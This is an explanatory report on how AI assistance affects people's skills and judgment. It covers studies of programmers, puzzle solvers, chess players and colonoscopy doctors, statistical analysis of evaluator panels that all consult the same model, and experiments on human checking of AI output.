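Programmers who check AI-written code need to understand it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well programmers learn a new tool while an AI helps them use it. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

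The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most like an evaluator's. The AI group was not significantly faster (about 23 minutes against 25), partly because some participants spent long periods writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they encountered errors and had to fix them. The Decoder notes that this group ran into many more errors specific to Trio. Someone who receives working code never sees these errors, so they don't learn what causes them.

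Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. In three patterns, people stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking only conceptual questions or by having the assistant write code and then questioning it until they understood. Average scores for these patterns ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people left most of the writing or debugging to the assistant, and the averages ranged from 24% to 39%. As with hints and answers, participants chose these patterns themselves. Each average also depends on only a handful of people, since there were 26 AI users across the six patterns.

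### Thinking before asking

Two experiments with logic puzzles looked more closely at how people use help. In both, participants put six objects in order by following a set of rules. They first worked alone for about 8 minutes. For the next 20 minutes, some could ask for help from a simulated AI that was always right. Then they all worked alone again.

The first, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), varied how much the AI revealed to its 132 participants. One group could learn the position of one object per puzzle and another group the positions of three, for a small deduction in points. A third group had no AI.

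People who asked the AI for help on more than 40% of puzzles did worse afterwards than people who had started at a similar level but had not used AI. They placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly, compared with 5.0, and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78. Lighter users did about as well as their matched counterparts. But people with similar starting scores may not be equally motivated, so heavy use may partly reflect a loss of interest that would have happened anyway.

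The comparison between the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and is more reassuring. People whose AI revealed three positions did no worse on average in the final stage than people who never had AI. Those whose AI revealed only one position did somewhat worse, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that the weaker help, which sometimes repeated what the rules already said, interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

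Despite the reassuring average, the AI may have affected weaker and stronger participants differently. Among people who started with below-average speed and accuracy, those with the more informative AI ended at 2.6 correct objects per minute, compared with 3.4 for those without AI. Among stronger participants, the AI group finished slightly ahead, at 5.2 against 4.8. Each of these subgroups had only about 20 people, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds up, an AI assistant could leave an evaluation team's average unchanged while its weakest members fall further behind.

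The follow-up, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), instead varied the penalty for requesting help. Each request revealed one position and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points, while a solved puzzle earned one point. The table shows how much the 124 participants improved between the two unaided stages.

| Randomly assigned group | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute | Seconds per puzzle in final stage |
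|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| Expensive help | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap help | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 |

Every group got better. People who could get help easily seem to have improved least, though the evidence for that difference is weak. In the final stage, they were as accurate as the others but clearly slower.

The number of times participants asked for help did not predict how much they improved. The share of time they spent thinking before asking did, but the result was barely statistically significant, and it is again a correlation because participants chose how long to think. Two evaluators could each consult an assistant 50 times a day, one after closely reading the answer they are judging and the other as soon as they open it. Only the first would be getting practice, but a count of consultations would be the same for both.

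Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's final performance from their performance while AI was available. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for people who had not. Managers who know only how well evaluators perform with an assistant will therefore tend to overestimate how well those evaluators would perform alone.

### Chess players who study their games with AI

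In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied chess players over a much longer period, following about 52,000 people on the site Lichess for more than five years. After a game, players can ask a chess program far stronger than any human to assess every move. The researchers looked at games against bots because they could tell who had probably asked for the analysis in those games.

Players asked for feedback on 21% of the games they won but only 11% of those they lost. Those who studied more of their losses later played more accurately, while those who studied more of their wins played less accurately. Sander de Jong's paper *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* concludes from this that the way players used feedback "determined whether they improved or stagnated".

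Riedl and Bogert themselves draw a different conclusion, because the benefit of studying losses and the harm of studying wins both disappeared when they adjusted for players' motivation. Motivated players study their losses and would probably have improved without AI. The adjustment relied on differences in when players discovered the feature and how heavily others were using it that day. It may be imperfect, since players who discover a feature early may also be keener. Even without the adjustment, the effects were tiny. Each additional loss studied was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in accuracy on a 100-point scale.

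The result is a reason for caution about the comparisons between answers and hints, or between heavy and light users, since motivation could produce those patterns too. It is less relevant to evaluators who see an assistant's verdict before deciding, because chess players get this feedback only after choosing every move themselves, so they still get the practice.

### Doctors who lost their AI on some days

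The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept working with and without it.

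In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. A fall of 6 percentage points would be serious, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

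A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment because other things can change at the same time. Suppose similar clinics without AI had gone from 28% to 24% over the same months. The AI could then explain only about 2 of the 6 points. Budzyń and colleagues had no such clinics to compare with.

The doctors' workload and the mix of patients also changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by tiring doctors or leaving them less time. More of the later patients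 were men, who have more adenomas, but the patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not check whether the doctors had hurried, because they had no data on how long each examination lasted.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies done with AI, also below the 28.4% from before they had AI, though that difference could be chance. In earlier randomized trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the doctors had merely become worse at working without AI, detection with it should have been higher than before. A heavier workload would explain low detection both with and without AI. So would a loss of attention that affected the doctors even while they used AI, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

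Other specialists dispute what the fall would mean if it were real. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to tasks the AI does not do, such as exposing every part of the bowel wall. They argue that this shift is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. That exception is crucial for evaluators, whose job is to catch a misleading model. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's authors say it was meant "to generate hypotheses" and call for rigorous trials. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, cites a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring sign.

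### Practice, persistence and knowledge

People may perform worse without AI for at least three reasons. They may have practiced less, be less willing to persist, or lack knowledge that they have forgotten or never acquired. A bias learned from the model is a separate problem, because it can mislead people who try hard and know the task well.

People who stop practicing a task often forget how to do it, but not always. An evaluator who stops checking citations for a month may become slower without forgetting how to check them. Forgetting probably takes longer. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team, which looked at accountants who had used automated software that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

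| Cause | What it predicts without AI | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less practice | People improve less if they did less of the work themselves | Puzzle experiments by Wu and colleagues |
| Less persistence | People skip problems they could solve, and rewards for correct answers help | Skipping rates in Liu and colleagues |
| Knowledge never acquired | People fail on material they first met with AI, even when they try | Quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin |
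| Knowledge forgotten | People fail at tasks they could once do, even when they try | The accountants in Scientific American |

Only Liu and colleagues measured persistence separately from correct answers. They suggest that quick answers from an AI make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do. Their experiments did not test either explanation. They also did not pay participants for correct answers on the final problems, which would have helped to show whether people were unable to solve them or unwilling to make the effort.

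Shen and Tamkin's study gives clearer evidence of missing knowledge. Most participants were experienced programmers learning something new, so their low scores can't be the result of a skill fading. Some may have put less effort into the quiz after using AI, but that would not easily explain why the gap was largest on finding errors.

The colonoscopy study doesn't separate the possible causes of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI made doctors less motivated and less focused. To rule out other trends over time, they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same argument, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. If the AI did cause the fall, it more plausibly did so by reducing their attention.

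If evaluators judge worse without the model, the employer's response should depend on the cause. Evaluators who have stopped trying might recover as soon as someone checks their work, while those who have forgotten how to judge a proof need retraining. New evaluators who have always had an assistant may never have learned how to judge a proof.

### From minutes to months

Short randomized experiments can show that AI help worsens unaided performance soon afterwards, but not how the effect changes over time. In the second fractions experiment, the AI group ended 6 points behind after a session of about 15 minutes. If they fell another 6 points behind with every such session, they would solve no problems after little more than three hours of use. The effect must therefore level off, but nobody knows when. None of these experiments tested people again on a later day, so the effect may also vanish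 overnight.

Evaluators also differ from the participants. Many already have the skill they need, and some will keep practising it because they read each answer before looking at the assistant's verdict. They may lose their jobs if they skip difficult items. On the other hand, they use an assistant for hundreds of hours, and much of their work is harder to check than a fraction problem.

Longer records exist, but they leave the cause uncertain. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those linked to two elite competitions. AI may have slowed the others down, or people who were already learning slowly may have relied on it more. More generally, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes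 that controlled studies can measure whether people acquire skill but are small, and that the larger datasets from everyday AI use do not record what people can do alone.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works one period with AI and one without, in random order. That design is weaker here because a lasting loss of skill would carry over from the first period into the second. For evaluators, a simpler trial would give a random half of a team an assistant for six months and regularly test everyone without it on items with known answers. Both halves would face the same changes in workload. The team could then remove the assistant and keep testing. If scores recovered within days, the assistant had probably reduced people's effort. If they recovered only after retraining, people had probably lost knowledge or never acquired it.

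## What is lost when many evaluators consult the same model?

When several evaluators rate the same item, an employer can average their scores or take a majority vote so that one person's mistake does not decide the result. This works only if the evaluators make different mistakes. If they all consult the same model, the group can become less accurate even as each evaluator becomes more accurate.

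### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem applies to majority votes on questions with two possible answers. If each voter is right more than half the time and voters make their errors independently, the majority is right more often as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

If three evaluators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of items (0.7³) and exactly two are right on 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right on 78.4%. With eleven such evaluators, the majority is right on 92%. But if the evaluators always err on the same items, the majority is right on 70%, however many vote.

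Now suppose all eleven evaluators consult the same assistant, which is also right 70% of the time. On each item, every evaluator has a 40% chance of adopting the assistant's verdict and otherwise judges alone. Each evaluator is still right 70% of the time, so testing them individually would detect no change, but the accuracy of the majority verdict falls from 92% to 78%.

The damage is concentrated on the items that the assistant gets wrong. An evaluator gets such an item right only by judging it alone and correctly, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Because this is below half, the theorem implies that adding evaluators makes the majority more likely to repeat the assistant's mistake. A majority of the eleven evaluators is right on 29% of these items, compared with 92% if they had never seen the assistant's verdicts.

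### The error of an advised panel

Scores on a scale follow the same logic. Suppose n evaluators each score an item, and their errors are independent, lean in neither direction and have a variance of 1. The assistant's error also has a variance of 1 and is independent of theirs. Everyone gives the assistant's score a weight of w, so each final score has an error of

(1 − w) × own error + w × assistant's error

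Averaging the final scores divides the variance of the first part by n, because the evaluators' own errors partly cancel out. It does nothing to the second part, which is identical for everyone. Variances grow with the square of the weights, so

error variance of the panel's mean = (1 − w)²/n + w²

With ten evaluators and a weight of 0.4, this comes to 0.036 + 0.16 = 0.196. That weight is close to the average in the advice-taking experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled. The table also converts the variances into points, assuming that one evaluator working alone has a typical error of 10 points out of 100.

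| Whose score | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 1 | 10 points |
| One evaluator with advice | 0.52 | 7.2 points |
| Mean of ten evaluators without advice | 0.10 | 3.2 points |
| Mean of ten evaluators with advice | 0.196 | 4.4 points |
| Mean of ten evaluators without advice and the assistant | 0.091 | 3.0 points |

Advice almost halves each evaluator's error variance but almost doubles the error variance of the panel as a whole. Adding evaluators cannot undo this harm, because the error they share contributes 0.16 to the panel's variance however large the panel is. Seven evaluators without advice have a combined error variance of 1/7, or about 0.143, which is lower than a panel of any size can reach with advice.

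The last row adds the same assistant as an eleventh vote instead of showing its score to the evaluators, and the panel improves. The difference is the assistant's weight, which is 9% as an eleventh vote but 40% when ten people each move two fifths of the way towards its score. If each evaluator gave the advice a weight of 1/11, the panel's error would be the same 0.091.

A weight of 0.5 on the assistant's advice is therefore too high for a panel, although it is best for a single evaluator with an equally accurate assistant. If all ten evaluators use it, the panel's error variance rises to 0.275. Egocentric discounting, which researchers usually treat as a mistake, reduces this error.

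Managers could easily miss the problem, since the evaluators' scores also move closer together. In the example, the spread of scores on an item shrinks from about 10 points to 6. The usual formula for the standard error divides the spread by the square root of the number of scores, so the panel's typical error would appear to fall from 3.2 points to 1.9, when it has actually risen to 4.4. The formula assumes independent errors, and a mistake that everyone shares does not widen the spread.

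### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

The correlation between two advised evaluators' errors is the variance they share divided by the variance each has, or 0.16/0.52 = 0.31. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

With ten evaluators and a correlation of 0.31, the mean of the ten advised scores is only as accurate as the mean of about 2.7 independent scores from equally accurate judges. At the same correlation, even an infinite panel would be no more accurate than 3.25 independent judges.

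*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to panels of AI models. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72% of 1,000 items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

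The difficulty of the items explained little of this gap. Hard items make any group of judges err together, but 93% of the gap remained after Kohli controlled for how much the human annotators had disagreed about each item. Using models from different companies did not help much either. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be among independent judges. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli puts the expected figure for independent judges at about 0.02%.

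By the same method, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. People who have never seen a model's advice also share errors, though much less than the models do. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the answer key was set by a human majority, so a mistake that most annotators made would count as correct.

### When does the loss disappear?

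A more accurate assistant can make up for the errors it adds. If its error variance is m instead of 1, the panel's error variance becomes (1 − w)²/n + w²m. With ten evaluators and a weight of 0.4, advice helps the panel when m is below 0.4, so the assistant's typical error must be less than about 63% of an evaluator's.

| Assistant's error variance | Ten without advice | Ten with advice (w = 0.4) | Assistant as an equal eleventh vote | Assistant as a separate vote with the best weight |
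|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.196 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.050 |

Keeping the assistant's judgment separate and giving it the right weight is never worse than showing everyone its advice. But giving an excellent assistant only one of eleven equal votes underuses it, and when m is 0.1, the panel that sees its advice does better. Choosing the best weight requires knowing how accurate the assistant is, which evaluators often don't know.

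Giving the advice less weight also removes the loss. If the assistant is as accurate as each evaluator, a panel of ten benefits from its advice when the weight is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Smaller panels can benefit at higher weights. At a weight of 0.4, the advice makes a panel of three more accurate, leaves a panel of four unchanged and makes a panel of five less accurate. A single evaluator benefits at any weight below 1, so the problem arises only when an employer combines several people's judgments.

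Evaluators may also share errors before they receive any advice, for example because they all trained on the same guidelines. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the mean of ten unadvised scores has an error variance of 0.28 instead of 0.10. Advice with a weight of 0.4 lowers this slightly, to 0.26, while counting the assistant as a separate vote would lower it to 0.24. Advice at that weight reduces the variance only if the correlation is above about 0.17. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters, so real panels could fall on either side of that threshold. These calculations assume that the assistant does not share the evaluators' common errors, which is doubtful for a model trained on human writing.

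Oversight depends on catching the assistant's mistakes as well as on average accuracy. If the assistant advising the eleven evaluators who vote yes or no is right 95% of the time, adopting its verdict on 40% of items now raises the majority's accuracy from 92% to 96%. But if the evaluators' own accuracy on the assistant's mistakes is still 70%, the majority still outvotes only 29% of those mistakes, compared with 92% without advice. The advice therefore helps an employer who wants the most accurate labels, but removes most of the check for one who wants people to catch the assistant's errors.

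### Evidence for keeping the model as a separate vote

In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), Abels and Lenaerts examined mixed groups of people and language models, expecting the two to complement each other because individual models were more accurate but people's answers were more varied. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared groups of 2 to 16 responders and found that mixed groups outperformed both all-human and all-model groups. Natali and colleagues (2026) likewise report that groups of people improved when an AI joined as a team member of average ability, and that groups still did better than individuals with AI support.

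The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with those of the rest of the group can add more than a stronger one who duplicates the other members.

### Do people's judgments converge?

The best-known experiment on the loss of variety in people's judgments did not involve AI. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve. The students gave five successive estimates for each of several questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Depending on the question, they saw the group's average after each round, everyone's individual estimates, or no information about the others' answers. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other.

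When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer was more often near the edge of the group's range, or outside it. These students also became more confident than those who had not seen other people's estimates.

Lorenz and colleagues explain the role of variety with an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

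group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

In the example of ten evaluators, advice lowers the average individual error by 0.48, from 1 to 0.52, and the variance of their scores by 0.576, from 0.9 to 0.324. Because the variance falls by more, the group's error rises by the difference, 0.096. If both had fallen by the same amount, the group's error would not have changed, which is roughly what happened in Zurich.

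The experiment is good evidence that seeing a common source reduces variety, but not that it makes groups less accurate. Collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. The students influenced one another, so the average they saw contained only errors that were already in the group, whereas a shared AI assistant brings in an error of its own.

Other researchers doubt that social influence usually harms groups. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the Zurich result surprising because earlier work had found that people became more accurate when they received statistics or arguments from their group. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* attributes part of the conflict in the research to how people's first estimates are distributed.

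Evaluators' judgments can become less varied without getting worse. For example, evaluators who all learn the correct rule for judging citations will agree more often and be right more often. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than a wide spread of estimates.

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021), the closest test with an AI adviser, supports the concern about panels. It combined experiments with a mathematical model and a simulation. People with AI advice became more accurate individually, but their choices converged and they lost "unique human knowledge", meaning what they knew and the AI did not. In the simulation, which formed groups from the experimental data, groups of people with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. The groups were simulated and the AI predates ChatGPT, but the result matches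 the pattern in the worked example, where individuals improved and the panel got worse.

People may keep more of their own judgment when they see advice less often. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people estimated risks with help from an algorithm. Features that had distinguished human estimates from the algorithm's almost completely disappeared when it advised people on every case, but remained when it advised them on only about a third of cases.

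Research outside the laboratory has not yet detected such a change, although the main test was weak. Spiro studied 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's collective forecasts moved towards what language models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro found no significant shift towards the models' predictions. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few forecasters can have used ChatGPT for long. Spiro also found no fall in the variance of the site's collective forecasts across questions, but this does not measure how much individual forecasters disagreed about the same question.

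In a small exercise from October 2026 that comes closer to evaluators' work, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*) had ChatGPT 5.1 write a critique, without a score, of a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Four researchers read the critique and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. The conference's four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the scores near the borderline.

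This is only an anecdote about one paper. The two sets of reviewers were different people, and the original reviewers gave their final scores after hearing the authors' reply. Two of the four new reviewers did not open the paper. Wang and colleagues also chose this paper partly because its reviewers had disagreed widely, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without a critique. A proper test would take many papers, give half of each paper's reviewers the same critique, and compare the spread of their scores with the other half's.

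### Would several AI advisers help?

An employer worried about shared errors might let evaluators consult several models. When Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini about 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging the advice of three equally accurate models cuts the error variance by only about 15%, compared with two thirds if their errors were independent. For the ten evaluators in the example, the panel's error would fall from 0.196 to 0.172, still well above the 0.10 they achieve without advice. Those models are now old, and newer ones may share fewer errors or more.

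Even so, using different models has some value. In an experiment reported in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered their error score by about 4% after reviewing one another's forecasts. Three copies of the same model did not improve when they did this.

How evaluators react when models agree also matters. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people each make 50 predictions with one, three or five simulated AI advisers. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, and participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

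Three advisers led to better final answers than one on the income and dating tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 74% with three and 71% with one. Five advisers brought no further gain, and the number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect on what people did. The table shows the results when most of the three advisers contradicted the participant's first answer.

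| Task | Switched, advisers unanimous | Switched, advisers split | Gave up a correct answer, advisers unanimous | Gave up a correct answer, advisers split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 68% | 35% |

Over-reliance (the last two columns) was about twice as common when the advisers were unanimous. With five advisers, a single dissenter clearly reduced switching on the reoffending task (from 67% to 38%) and the dating task (from 65% to 42%), but not on the income task. When five advisers split three to two, final answers were no more accurate than first answers.

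Tsuchiya and Baba attribute part of this to pressure to conform, but much of it could be sensible inference. When three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time all agree, they are right 93% of the time, so a person who is unsure should usually follow them. Participants who reported feeling more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the six groups with several advisers. The experiment also did not control when the advisers agreed, so unanimous items may have differed from the others in other ways. It measured each person's reliance, not whether different people's answers became more alike. But at these rates, if everyone saw the same panel and it was unanimously wrong, most of those who began with the right answer would abandon it.

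Whether people should trust agreement among advisers depends on how often independent advisers would agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates this for equally accurate advisers, counting a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisers are on each side. Disagreement is normal even in an excellent panel. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but the panel is visibly divided on 61% of questions.

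As panels grow, both a correct majority and a visible split become almost certain, and which is more likely depends on the advisers' accuracy. If each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below 80%, a split becomes more likely once the panel is large enough, which means 14 or more advisers if each is right 70% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues did not test how people respond to these splits.

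Their calculation also offers a way to detect shared errors. A panel has what they call a "dissent deficit" if it splits less often than independent judges would. The nine models in Kohli's panel were right on about 68% of items on average. If they had been independent and every item equally hard, all nine would have been right on about 3% of items, but they were all right on 29%. An employer could make the same comparison for human evaluators who share an assistant. Five independent evaluators who are each right 80% of the time should disagree on 67% of equally hard yes-or-no items. Frequent unanimity might mean that they share the assistant's errors, but easy items and differences in skill also reduce disagreement, so the employer would have to adjust for both first.

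## Does AI help make human checking of AI output better or worse?

Many of the experiments so far used faces, puzzles or forecasts as stand-ins for evaluators' work. Others have tested oversight more directly, by asking people to check an AI's output with an AI's help. The help usually makes people more accurate when the AI is right, but when the AI is wrong, the effect on their accuracy depends largely on what it shows them.

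In rater assistance, a rater sees an AI's search results, criticisms or suggested verdict while rating an item. In consultancy, a judge hears one model argue for an answer and then decides whether to accept it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one.

Consultancy resembles a judge-advisor system, and is one if the judge also answers before hearing the model. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline that debate should beat. They usually assign the model an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In open consultancy, the model defends the answer it would have given anyway, as AI assistants in the workplace usually do.

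### Research that strengthened belief in wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested open consultancy with 106 freelancers over several weeks. Each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For every question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4 (now an old model), revised their probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

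GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After roughly 16 hours of research each, the participants were right on 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look into. They did no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

The research even made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although they moved further toward its correct ones. Some wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. The suggested research questions were little help. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these questions would point a non-expert in the right direction. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But everyone who did the research had seen GPT-4's answer first, so some of the errors may reflect how hard the original questions were.

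The same paper reanalyses a well-known early success from 2022, in which people chatting with a language model beat both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who ended up right had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking to the model did harm. The pattern fits a strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and copy the model otherwise. If a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the rest, this strategy scores 82%, which is better than either would do alone. But the person catches none of the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves.

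A more capable model doesn't solve this problem. An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), cites earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. This made the judges less accurate, because the consultants had to defend wrong answers half the time.

### Showing raters evidence or verdicts

The most detailed test of rater assistance is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Specially trained raters supplied the correct verdicts. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed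 as its confidence.

In the first wave, 475 people worked without help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave an accuracy of 89.3%, an example of complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone.

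The second wave tested what to show people when they rated difficult sentences. It had ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and the other nine each saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for five of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
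|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated from the rest of the row) |
| Two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts | 64.9% | No detectable change | No detectable change |

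Showing raters the evidence alone was the only display that helped them when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when it was right, but much worse when it was wrong. Showing a verdict and a confidence figure without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. The harm from showing a verdict on its own was not statistically significant.

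Evidence may be safer partly because it was often sound even when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, but an AI can find the right web page and draw the wrong conclusion from it. An assistant that picked misleading quotations might do more harm.

The average in the fourth row of the table combines two opposite effects. These raters' accuracy rose by about 15 points on sentences the AI got right and fell by about 16 on those it got wrong. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so the average rose slightly. If raters reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 95% of the time, their average would rise by about 13 points. They would still miss 55 of every 100 mistakes it made, compared with 38 or 39 when working alone.

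Paying raters more for accuracy did not fix the over-reliance. In additional groups, raters earned double pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. With this incentive, unaided raters did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67% instead of 61%), but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided ones. In the puzzle experiment by Shaw and Nave, payment combined with feedback made people reject more wrong answers, so the feedback may have mattered more than the money.

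A follow-up round collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take majority votes. Combining these votes with the AI's high-confidence verdicts gave 91.3%, the study's best result. However, Jain and colleagues opened this round to all previous participants, and they note that practice may explain some of the improvement.

### When the raters improved

In a third wave, people from the same pool checked the whole set again. Unaided raters were now right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1%. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

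A likely explanation is that experienced raters could find the evidence themselves, so the display mainly added verdicts that were right only 60.5% of the time. Following those verdicts also lowers a good rater's accuracy more than a weak one's. If raters copy the AI on 30% of the sentences, accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point for those who would be right 62% of the time alone, and by about four points for those who would be right 74.1% of the time.

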